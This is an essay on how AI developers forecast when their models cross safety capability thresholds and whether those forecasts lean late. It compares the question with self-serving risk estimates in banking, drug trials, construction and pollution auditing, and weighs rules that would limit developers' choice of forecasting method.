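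Yet the same scores also support the opposite answer. By the formula above, the ratio measured from Opus 4.6 was still about 1.9 in September, seven months after that model's release. In October, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving at about twice their earlier pace, but it also had confidential evidence, so the agreement may be a coincidence. The measured pace roughly doubles if the count includes the jump and doesn't change if the count starts afterward. A person deciding how fast to prepare safeguards should probably include the jump, since another could come at any time.

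In the summary of the September card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research was "in line with current trends". A reader might therefore take the current trend to be the steep line from April. According to the body of the card, the new model is roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview, which has the same slope as the older trend but at a higher level. The phrase is accurate in that sense, but it can reassure readers only if they know which trend Anthropic meant, and the card doesn't include a new slope ratio, which would identify it.

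The index also can't reliably rule out AI-driven acceleration. In April, Anthropic argued that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't be speeding it up. By September, it believed that its recent models had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". Suppose research gets harder, so that the pace would have halved without AI. If AI doubles that pace, the slope ratio is exactly 1. Anthropic could fairly reply that a loop which only keeps progress steady isn't the explosive kind it fears, but the slope could stay steady even while AI's contribution was large and growing.

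The September card also describes a clearer test. In CoBench, an internal Anthropic benchmark, a model is given a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic expects a model able to replace its research staff to score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Anthropic can still revise this figure, but outsiders would see the change.

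METR also tested the model and thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR said it had not set out to check whether the model crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. Ten weeks after the September card, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based mainly on what it expected from future models. Anthropic had warned in the card that its indicators lag and that it would have trouble measuring very recent acceleration.

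### Forecasts that came early

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest case of a developer erring on the side of caution. OpenAI confirmed on September 1, 2026 that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It could have waited until then to say anything, but it had warned two weeks earlier that this might happen. So a developer will sometimes act on incomplete evidence even when doing so costs it money. But the evidence concerned a model that already existed, so the case doesn't show how OpenAI would choose between two forecast curves if the threshold were still nine months away.

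On the same day that OpenAI confirmed Astra's status, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers for cybersecurity. The model had built working exploits for the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, with some of the browser's defences removed. Anthropic wrote that it was getting closer to the upper tier but had yet to see "novel offensive capability". But in April, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Presumably "novel" refers to new methods of attack rather than new flaws, but a stricter company could take it to include new flaws. Both companies' decisions may be right, since their models and thresholds differ.

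The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Company leaders were the only group whose public predictions overestimated progress, and they did so only slightly. AI experts underestimated it. Superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the general public did worst.

This is good evidence against the idea that developers always predict slow progress. It is weaker evidence about safety forecasts, because leaders who speak in public have a reason to impress investors. The analysts who decide when a threshold is near have a different audience, and nobody has scored enough of their forecasts to compare them with the leaders' public ones.

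Todd's results also make it harder to prove bias. People with no stake in the answer mostly predicted too little progress, so a developer whose safety forecast also predicted too little may have made the same mistake.

### Latitude and bias

In April 2026, an analyst could have defended either answer on whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold, using only figures published in good faith, so the developer had enough freedom to decide the outcome. The analyst could have concluded that the model crossed it by using the later breakpoint, applying Greenblatt's elasticity, assuming that the staff had slightly underestimated their gains, and accepting a link to AI that was only plausible. Following Anthropic would have led to the opposite conclusion.

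Bias is harder to find. The best evidence is that Anthropic twice double-checked only the results that made its models look more capable, first in the February survey and then with the claims about Mythos Preview. Both checks made Anthropic more likely to conclude that the threshold had not been crossed. But the public knows about them largely because Anthropic disclosed them, as it had disclosed its trouble with buffers in 2024. Anthropic also made choices that went against its interest, including publishing the ratio of 4.3 and loosening the threshold's wording in July.

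A better test is to compare Anthropic with outsiders who saw the same evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, and its tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's findings. The two disagreed only about the August risk report, which covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic waited until November 10. If they had crossed it, Anthropic was about four months late, a meaningful delay compared with a nine-month lead time, but METR was not sure that they had.

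Anthropic also had less reason to delay than the developer in the running example. In its February report, Anthropic said that if it became less sure that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, it would have to write more comprehensive risk reports, which is a much smaller burden than holding back a model. A company that behaves well when little is at stake may also do so under greater pressure, but no developer has yet published a forecast made under those conditions.

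## What happened when banks, drug companies and builders chose their own methods

For decades, companies in other industries have made or paid for estimates that would cost them money if the results were unfavorable. Researchers have compared many of those estimates with what happened afterwards.

### German banks and their borrowers

A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Regulators require more of it for riskier loans, and banks generally want to use as little as they can. Since 2007, the international Basel II rules have let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank must hold for the loan.

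*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) relies on Germany's gradual introduction of these rules. A bank could move a group of loans to the new system only after its supervisor had approved the model, and the whole process could take five years. In the meantime, the bank's own estimates determined the capital required for some of its loans but not for others.

When two banks lent to the same firm in the same year, their estimates of its chance of default could be compared directly. The estimate was 22–29% lower when it determined how much capital the bank had to hold than when it did not. Correcting an error of that size would raise the capital needed for a typical loan by 12.5–17.5%.

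The low estimates were also wrong. For loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' own estimates, more borrowers defaulted than the banks had predicted in every year from 2008 to 2012. For their other loans, the same 45 banks predicted defaults almost exactly in the first year and slightly overestimated them afterwards. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the first group of loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

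The errors were largest where banks gained most from them. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in the estimated chance of default reduces required capital most on the safest loans. In the quarter of loans that looked safest, banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers would default, and 0.53% did. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks for the same firm in the same year.

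Competition between banks could be a more innocent explanation for some of this. When several banks compete to lend to a firm, the one whose model is too optimistic about the firm may make the best offer and win the loan. A bank could then end up with the borrowers it had misjudged, even if its model was right on average. The evidence partly fits this explanation, because banks didn't lower their estimates when existing loans moved to the new system, and most of the error came from new loans. But banks charged higher interest on loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' estimates, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier. Behn and colleagues think the banks used the discretion that the rules gave them, and don't accuse them of fraud.

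German supervisors had approved every one of these models, and banks had to validate them each year. An AI developer's forecast gets much less scrutiny. In both cases, though, the company that builds the model is worse off if the estimate is high.

Banks can check their forecasts against many more outcomes than AI developers can. Suppose a bank puts the chance of default at 1.5% when it is really 2%. Out of 10,000 borrowers, about 200 will default when the bank expected 150, which is far too many to blame on chance. Out of 100 borrowers, about two will default when the bank expected 1.5, a difference too small to notice. A capability threshold gives a forecaster only one outcome. If a developer's forecasts are two months late on average, with the 4-month standard deviation from the running example, it would take about 16 independent crossings to show the bias at the usual level of confidence.

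### Fifteen banks rating the same loans

An outsider can also look for bias before anyone knows the outcome by comparing estimates of the same thing from companies with different amounts to gain. In the US, groups of banks often share a large loan, and each bank has to estimate the borrower's chance of default. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' estimates for about 7,600 borrowers between 2010 and 2013.

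Some banks' estimates were consistently above the median for the loans they shared, and others' were below it. Banks with less capital tended to give the lower estimates. Across whole portfolios, the gap between the estimates of a low-capital bank and a high-capital one could reach one percentage point, compared with an average estimate of 2.5%. For a typical loan, a gap that size could change the amount that counts towards capital requirements by a third.

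Plosser and Santos found the same relationship when they compared each bank with itself over time. A permanent difference in attitude, such as bold banks holding less capital and also worrying less about their borrowers, therefore can't explain it. The effect was concentrated in loans to private companies, where banks have more room for judgment. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on the loans less well. The later journal version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, reaches the same conclusion.

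Behn and colleagues found the most bias in risk estimates for loans to safe borrowers. They took this as a sign of incentives, because a small cut in those estimates saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks' bias was greater for risky borrowers and drew the same conclusion, because risky loans need a bigger cut to save the same capital. Each argument is reasonable, but if incentives can explain either pattern, neither is much of a test, and we should be a little less confident that incentives caused the bias. The link between low capital and bias is better evidence, since both studies found it in the same direction.

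The same comparison would work for AI. If several developers forecast when the best public model will reach a month-long time horizon, outsiders could check, before any model reaches it, whether the companies facing the most expensive safeguards give the latest dates. But Plosser and Santos had thousands of shared loans, and with perhaps five developers, one unusual company could produce the whole pattern.

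### Trading risk in good times and bad

Banks also estimate how much they could lose on their trading, usually with a measure called value-at-risk, or VaR. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $50 million expects to lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in a hundred. A higher VaR raises the bank's capital requirement.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers 497 quarterly reports from 16 large banks between 2002 and 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that forecasts accurately should lose more than its value-at-risk (VaR) about 0.63 times a quarter. The average was 0.54, which looks like good, slightly cautious forecasting.

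| Period | Days per quarter with losses above VaR |
|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

For most of these years, then, the banks overstated their risk, so a conflict of interest doesn't always lead to low estimates. *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) had found an even stronger pattern of overstatement at Canada's six largest banks, where losses exceeded VaR on two days, compared with an expected 74.

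Begley and colleagues found that banks whose capital had fallen did worse than other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more days with excess losses in the following quarter, which brought the total to about three times the usual number. Because this comparison is within quarters, it suggests that the financial crisis may not fully explain the bad years, although markets did become much more volatile than anyone's models assumed.

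The same study also compared banks on either side of a penalty threshold. A bank faces closer supervision and a higher capital requirement if it has five or more excess losses in a year, meaning days when its losses exceed its own risk estimate. A bank with four therefore has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just below it. Some of them may have had worse models, but it would be odd for model quality to drop so sharply between four and five. Sizova also found underreporting in a larger set of banks.

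Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that the VaR banks reported varied systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the data history. Banks with little capital chose less conservative methods. An AI developer has the same kind of freedom when choosing a forecast's functional form and fitting window.

Even frequent checks can fail if a bank chooses what to check its model against. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their value-at-risk (VaR) models against profits that included fees and commissions. This income offsets trading losses, so a model that understates risk can still pass. The models may therefore have been less cautious in the good years than they appeared. An AI developer has a similar opportunity when it chooses the settings for the tests that would show a model has crossed a threshold.

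The good years also show why a record of cautious forecasts may be weak evidence of how a forecaster will behave once it benefits from a low estimate. A regulator who judged these banks in 2006 would have concluded that they exaggerated their risks, but they had plenty of capital then and little to gain from a low estimate. An AI developer may also have had little to gain from low estimates if its forecasts have so far affected only how many reports it writes.

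### How JPMorgan halved its measured risk

In January 2012, JPMorgan changed a risk model while its risk, as measured by that model, was over the limit. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs the events from nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges.

The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had a large portfolio of credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts). In 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its capital requirements. The simplest way would have been to sell some of the riskiest holdings. Instead, in a December email, the office's head of credit trading, Javier Martin-Artajo, proposed cutting risk-weighted assets, the measure on which those requirements are based, by $13 billion. More than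 half of the reduction would come from changing the models.

One of the changes was a new VaR model. Martin-Artajo gave the job to Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the traders and had never designed a VaR model. Hagan later told the subcommittee that he had felt rushed.

On January 16, the office's VaR passed its limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank past its limit of $125 million. The bank stayed above that limit for four days. On January 20, the office's chief risk officer told his boss that the most important remedy was the new model, which he expected to cut the office's VaR by 44%. Martin-Artajo forwarded the message to Hagan and told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", the people who had to approve the new model.

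Three days later, chief executive Jamie Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. This gave the office until the end of the month to get the new model approved. By January 27 the office had also exceeded its own temporary limit.

The new model was approved on January 30, and the bank applied it to trading from January 27. For that day, the old model gave a VaR of $132 million and the new one gave $66 million. The change put the office well within its $95 million limit without it selling anything. Someone had recommended lowering the limit to $70 million to suit the new model, but the bank left it unchanged.

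The traders used the extra room to expand the portfolio, whose net face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. In early April, the new model put the office's VaR at $68 million, while the old model would have put it at $192 million. The bank went back to the old model on May 10. By the end of the year, the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

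Part of JPMorgan's defence was good. Work on the new model had started months before the breach, and the bank believed that the old model overstated risk. Hagan had evidence for this. Losses should have exceeded the old model's VaR on about 12 days a year, but he told the subcommittee that they hadn't done so once in the previous year. In his written description of the new method, he called it conservative and expected it to give higher figures.

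The way the bank made the change is harder to defend. It normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but skipped that step here. The reviewers noticed that Hagan had to enter data into spreadsheets by hand, but approved the model before he had fixed this. The model also contained a calculation error that probably halved the volatility it used. The bank's main regulator received routine notices about both the breach and the new model, and asked no questions.

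The developer in the running example could do the same. If it adopted a method that halved its measured time horizon just before work on safeguards was due, it could wait four months instead of two weeks. It might well have a good reason, as JPMorgan did. The reviewers should have worried about the timing and about everyone knowing beforehand which way the result would change.

The new model's figures were too low, but this went undetected for months, until the portfolio's mounting losses helped to expose the model's flaws. An AI developer that wrongly halved its measured time horizon might have no such losses to reveal the mistake, and outsiders would not normally be able to read its emails.

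### Drug trials that pass every quality check

Drug companies design and pay for many of the trials that test their own products. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, published the main study of how this affects results, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017). The study combined 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

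Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to find that the treatment worked (95% range 19–37%), and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. There was too little evidence to tell whether they also reported fewer harms.

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored trials and others on the standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether patients dropped out. The sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. So the faults that the usual checklists cover can't explain the sponsored trials' more favourable results.

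A company can also design a trial to favour its own drug, by picking a weak competing drug or giving the competitor at a poor dose. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) looked at trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. The three results in the title can't all be right, even if each trial was competently run.

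Some of the gap may be harmless, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. And in one well-studied case the bias disappears. Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry Sponsorship Bias in Research Findings*, analysed 183 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. After accounting for the statin and dose used in each trial, they found about the same effect in sponsored trials as in the others. A simple laboratory test measures cholesterol, so researchers have less room to interpret it than the symptoms of schizophrenia.

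An audit of AI forecasts could miss bias in the same way if it checked the data and the curve fitting but not the choice of tasks or success rate. The statin result suggests bias should be smaller when everyone measures the same clearly defined thing.

But a drug trial measures what has already happened to real patients, and a rival company or public body can test the same drug again. Nobody can rerun a forecast made before a model crosses a capability threshold, and the developer may be the only one with access to its newest model.

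### Building costs, and the argument over lying

Forecasts of construction costs have more in common with forecasts of AI progress. Both are made years in advance, and by the time anyone can check them, the decisions they supported are hard to reverse. The people who want a construction project usually supply the cost estimate, and a low estimate helps them get the project approved.

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) examined 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion in total. Nearly nine out of ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28%. Overruns averaged 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

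Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that lying explained the underestimates better than error did. If the errors were honest, about as many projects should come in under the forecast as over it, and forecasters should have learned from 70 years of overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also thought optimism was a poor explanation for mistakes that professionals kept making for so long. Deliberate underestimation fit the pattern better because it helped projects win approval and nobody had much reason to stop.

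Optimism can also produce one-sided errors that experience doesn't correct, so such errors don't by themselves prove deception. Psychologists have found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they have nobody to deceive and remember that similar tasks took longer. Flyvbjerg later gave optimism more weight, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2009), which he wrote with Garbuio and Lovallo, treats optimism and deception as complementary explanations.

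Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) pointed out in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* that overruns can arise even if every forecast is unbiased. Suppose two possible railways would each cost $100 million, and unbiased estimates of each have a standard deviation of $20 million. If the government builds whichever looks cheaper, the chosen estimate will average about $89 million, and the project will run roughly 13% over. Similarly, if an AI developer's managers adopted whichever of several honest forecasts gave the latest date, that date would tend to be too late.

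The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate the final cost is compared with. Odeck (2004) compared final costs with planning estimates for 620 Norwegian road projects and found an average overrun of only about 8%. Critics of Flyvbjerg, including Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, have objected that comparing the first estimate with the final bill counts later changes to the project as forecasting errors. Critics of an AI developer could make a similar mistake by comparing its forecast for one version of a threshold with the date a model crossed a different version.

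The construction data show much more reliably that forecasts were too low than why they were. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had data on 258 finished projects and still couldn't settle whether the low forecasts were intentional. The reason would be even harder to establish for AI, because disinterested forecasters have also mostly predicted too little progress.

### Who pays the pollution auditor

All of this evidence comes from comparing companies under their existing incentives, so something other than the conflict of interest could explain the differences. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed the incentives and observed the results.

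Gujarat required many factories to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator and randomly put about half of 473 factories under a new system.

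In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, instead of letting the factory choose, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers went back to some of the factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

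This is the strongest evidence that the conflict of interest causes the bias, because chance decided which factories were in which group. But random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements were introduced together, so it doesn't show which change mattered most, and a regulator that copied only one of them might get much less of the benefit. Evidence from banking also supports independence. In a later review of that evidence, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) found that banks have less discretion when there is more distance between them and their supervisors.

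AI developers also choose the outside groups that assess them and agree the terms of the assessment with them. These assessors may be far more honest than Gujarat's auditors, but they have a similar reason not to upset the company that gives them access. There are too few developers to repeat the experiment on them with much statistical power.

Many of the Gujarat auditors reported false readings, which is cruder than choosing a convenient method. An engineer could expose them by remeasuring the same chimney. Someone checking an AI forecast could likewise retest the current model and redo the arithmetic. But if the developer had assumed a doubling time of 4 months and the checker preferred 3.6, no measurement could show in advance which would hold over the next nine months.

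## Rules that limit the choice of method

Nobody can prove a developer's estimate of the doubling time wrong before the threshold is crossed, but a rule can dictate some of the choices behind a forecast or reduce their effect.

| Rule | What it settles | What the developer can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the method in advance | Every choice the framework spells out | The method itself, before the results arrive |
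| Run old and new methods side by side | When a change takes effect | All five choices, if it changes them early |
| Publish every specification | Nothing | All five, though readers see the alternatives |
| Act on the earliest date from an agreed set | Functional form, fitting window, reference models | Measure and trigger probability, unless fixed separately |
| Cap the predicted wait with a standard formula | The combined effect of form, window and reference models | Trigger probability, and how well it tests its models |
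| Give outsiders the data | Nothing | All five, though others can publish rival dates |
| Pool forecasts across companies | Reference models, and one company's extreme choices | Anything that suits every company |
| Compare with what investors hear | The growth rate, if both audiences get the same measure | The measure |

### Fixing the method in advance

The most direct rule requires the developer to write the whole specification into the framework before the results arrive, so that it can't pick the latest of several dates. If the developer would otherwise have chosen among five independent, equally good specifications, the rule removes an average delay of 3.5 months.

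But a developer can also choose a lenient method at the start. It could fix an 80% success rate and a 90% trigger probability years ahead, knowing without any data that both postpone work on safeguards. These two choices determine how much risk other people bear, so a regulator should make or at least approve them.

A vague method also lets a developer choose among forecasts. For example, "We will extrapolate METR's time horizons" leaves the tasks, models and years unspecified. The method should be specific enough that an outsider with the framework and the test results would get the same date as the developer. The surest way to achieve this is to publish the code.

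The main objection to fixing a method is that it becomes outdated, and recent history supports this. Suppose a framework had fixed METR's tasks and seven-month doubling time in March 2025. By May 2026, those tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the developer could not have seen its models reach 29.5 hours, the point at which work on the safeguards should start. Even with perfect monthly measurements, the old doubling time would have made the safeguards more than four months late. The framework would also have kept the mistake in METR's code.

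Fixing a procedure instead of a number would partly solve this problem. If the framework had required a new fit every month to the record-setting models of the previous two years, the forecast would have reflected the faster pace without a change of method. Developers will still sometimes need to change their methods, because no procedure can supply harder tasks when the old ones run out.

### Regulating changes instead of forbidding them

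A rule can let developers change methods and still remove most of what they would gain by choosing when to change. A developer that wants a new method would publish the crossing date under both the old and new methods, run them side by side for, say, six months, and act on the earlier date until that period ends. JPMorgan badly needed a period of parallel running in 2012 but skipped it, contrary to its usual practice.

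In the running example, the developer could drop the public tasks on the day work was due to start and later switch to an 80% success rate, postponing the start by more than 14 months. Under the overlap rule, the developer starts work in two weeks because the old method still counts. If dropping the public tasks was right, work starts 2.7 months early, a fairly small waste.

A rule that fixes the forecasting method for six months could make a developer keep using a method with a known error. But the error METR found would have made the developer start safeguards at most 1.2 months early. For larger errors, the rule could allow an exception if an outside reviewer agrees.

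Saturated tasks are a harder case, because the old method then gives no usable answer. The rule could treat any model too capable for the old tasks as having reached the level at which work on safeguards starts. If the tasks are reliable up to 16 hours, work would start at 16 hours instead of 29.5, or about 3.2 months early. A developer could avoid starting early by paying for harder tasks before models outgrow the old ones, which is what a regulator would want.

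A developer could get around a six-month overlap by announcing its change seven months before work is due. That is still better than a change on the last day, since outsiders have six months to object. The rule also doesn't stop a developer from declining to adopt a new test that would bring the date forward, so outsiders need a right to propose changes as well.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the change can take effect before the developer publishes it, and a developer that leaves its forecasting method out of the framework can change the method without telling anyone. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the law. That choice will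 also matter in New York and Illinois, where SB 53 has inspired similar rules.

### Acting on the earliest date

Publishing the results of every specification, as in a multiverse analysis, doesn't oblige the developer to act, and whoever chooses the specifications controls the range of results. Under a stricter rule, the developer and its regulator would agree on a set of specifications, and work on safeguards would start once the earliest predicted threshold crossing was no further away than the time needed to build them. The developer would then gain nothing by adding specifications that predict later crossings, because only the earliest date would count.

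Critics could pad the list instead. Someone who wants to stop a developer altogether could propose a curve that crosses the threshold next week. The set therefore needs an entry test, and past data can supply one. Would the specification, starting from the best model of a year ago, have predicted today's time horizon to within a factor of two? The running example has a time horizon of 2.7 hours a year ago and 27 hours today. (The 3.6-month row fits perfectly because the example assumes that doubling time.)

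| Doubling time | Prediction for today | Result | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 months | about 210 hours | Fails, 8 times too high | in 5 months |
| 89 days | 46 hours | Passes | in 7.7 months |
| 3.6 months | 27 hours | Passes | in 9.5 months |
| 131 days | 19 hours | Passes | in 11.3 months |
| 7 months | 9 hours | Fails, 3 times too low | in 18.4 months |

The test excludes the critics' fastest trend and the developer's slowest one. The earliest remaining date implies that work should have started 1.3 months ago, less than two months before the start in the base case.

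Curves that bend upwards make little difference here because the threshold is so close. If a critic proposed a curve in which each doubling takes 30% less time than the last, the crossing would come only 2.2 months earlier. That curve also fails the test, since it implies a time horizon of 7 hours a year ago. It would matter more with a distant threshold, such as 2,000 hours, where it gives a crossing in less than 11 months instead of 22.

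A determined critic could still draw a curve that follows the data until today and then rises sharply. The rule could exclude such curves by allowing a specification only after it has made six months of reasonably accurate forecasts.

Past data can't show that a success rate or a trigger probability is wrong, so this kind of test doesn't work for either. A critic who adds a 20% success rate puts the crossing 2.5 months in the past. The framework should fix both values first, and the set should include only specifications that differ in ways data can test.

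Even if every specification is plausible, a larger set gives an earlier date. With a standard deviation of 3 months between independent specifications, the earliest of five comes 3.5 months before the average, and the earliest of twenty comes 5.6 months before it. If the average is right and the overall uncertainty is 4 months, as before, acting on the earliest of five is equivalent to setting a trigger probability of about 19%, and acting on the earliest of twenty is equivalent to setting one of about 8%. A regulator that decides how many specifications to admit is therefore deciding how cautious to be, and it might do better to choose the trigger probability openly.

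### A floor like the one for banks

Bank regulators had a similar problem with internal models and limited how much a bank could gain from them. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes international banking rules, agreed on an output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but the risk-weighted assets it reports can't fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank must report $72.5 billion. The EU began phasing in the floor at 50% in 2025, and its rules raise it to 72.5% in 2030.

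For crossing dates, the danger is a wait that is too long, so the equivalent would be a cap. A public body would publish a standard forecast, for instance an exponential with METR's latest doubling time. The developer could use any method it liked, provided that

developer's predicted wait ≤ standard predicted wait ÷ 0.725

In the running example, the standard wait is 9.5 months, so the developer can predict at most 13.1 months. Work starts when the developer's predicted wait falls to the 9-month lead time. A developer that always predicts the maximum will start when the standard wait reaches 6.5 months, which is about three months from now and 2.5 months later than under the standard forecast.

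Whether the developer chooses a seven-month doubling time or an S-curve that never reaches the threshold, it can't postpone work by more than 27.5% of the lead time relative to the standard. The limit still allows small, honest disagreements, so a developer that prefers a 10% longer doubling time can use it.

The cap also has weaknesses. Both forecasts start from the measured ability of the newest model, so a developer that tests the model with poor settings gets a later date from each. The formula can become outdated, though a public body has less reason than a developer to leave it that way. Companies would lobby over the formula and the percentage, as banks did over theirs. The cap doesn't limit the trigger probability unless the standard forecast includes one.

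The Basel floor applies to a bank's total, so caution about some loans can offset optimism about others. For AI, the cap should instead apply to each threshold separately, because starting early on protections against hacking doesn't make up for starting late on those against biological weapons. Each threshold would then need its own standard formula. METR's trend might work as the formula for software, but biology has no comparable trend yet.

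### One measure for every company

In autumn 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers report one common measure, called perplexity. When a model reads a text, it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The measure depends on the probability it gave to the token that really did:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

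perplexity = e^loss

Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI tracks the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on text that it keeps out of training.

Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the losses that OpenAI published, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

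A model's loss has several advantages as the basis for a forecast trigger. Measuring it doesn't require timing humans on tasks or setting a required success rate, and developers don't have to find harder tasks as models improve. Developers can also predict loss unusually well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A developer could therefore often know before a training run starts whether it will cross a limit.

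It is much harder to predict when better training methods will arrive. Kanchwala notes that OpenAI's loss curve sped up steeply in 2026. So even with a common measure, the developer can still choose the curve and fitting window for any forecast beyond the next run.

Setting the limit also requires forecasting what a model will be able to do at a loss no model has reached. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If that is still true, a limit of 0.70 could take effect too late for one danger and far too early for another.

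A developer could game the limit as well. Reinforcement learning brings out abilities after the stage that the loss measures, so a developer could keep its loss just above the limit and do more reinforcement learning instead. The loss also depends on which texts the developer uses and how it divides them into tokens. A 3% difference in measurement is about as large as the gap between 0.70 and 0.68. Every developer would therefore have to be tested on the same hidden texts, preferably by someone else.

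Pachocki acknowledged that publishing these figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. OpenAI published them anyway, which weakens the argument that it is too risky for any developer to disclose its rate of progress.

### Pooling forecasts across companies

The EU's Code lets developers base their estimated timelines on forecasts they make jointly. A joint forecast would settle some disputes about reference models, since it could cover every company's models, including unreleased ones. It would also limit the effect of one company's odd choices, especially if it used the median of the companies' forecasts.

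Pooling forecasts from several companies doesn't remove a bias that the companies share. If each of five developers reports the latest of five equally good dates, each forecast is 3.5 months late on average, and so is the average of all five. Because pooling reduces random error, the result might look more trustworthy than a single company's forecast while being just as late.

Pooling forecasts would help more if the organizer published each company's forecast and included forecasters with nothing to gain. Outsiders could then check whether the companies facing the most expensive safeguards gave the latest dates. Researchers did a similar check on banks that shared loans. Companies may resist, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says they find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information with competitors in private.

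In the EU, this could happen in the taskforce where the Code's signatories meet the AI Office. The taskforce discussed pooled forecasts in March 2026, but little is public about what followed. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarizes the July 17 meeting and doesn't mention pooled forecasts. The summary is only a few paragraphs long, so the work may be continuing without being reported.

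The July meeting did cover "marginal-risk" clauses, which can let a developer avoid a forecast trigger without changing the forecast. Some frameworks include these clauses for cases where a developer may consider going ahead because a competitor is already deploying an unsafe system. The AI Office said that developers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. If developers use them more freely, even a perfect forecasting rule will achieve little.

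### Giving outsiders the data

Outsiders who have a developer's results can fit their own curves and show how unusual the developer's choice is. They would need each model's scores, the test settings, and the date staff first had the model. Brinsa calls that date one of the most useful in METR's October assessment of Anthropic, because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

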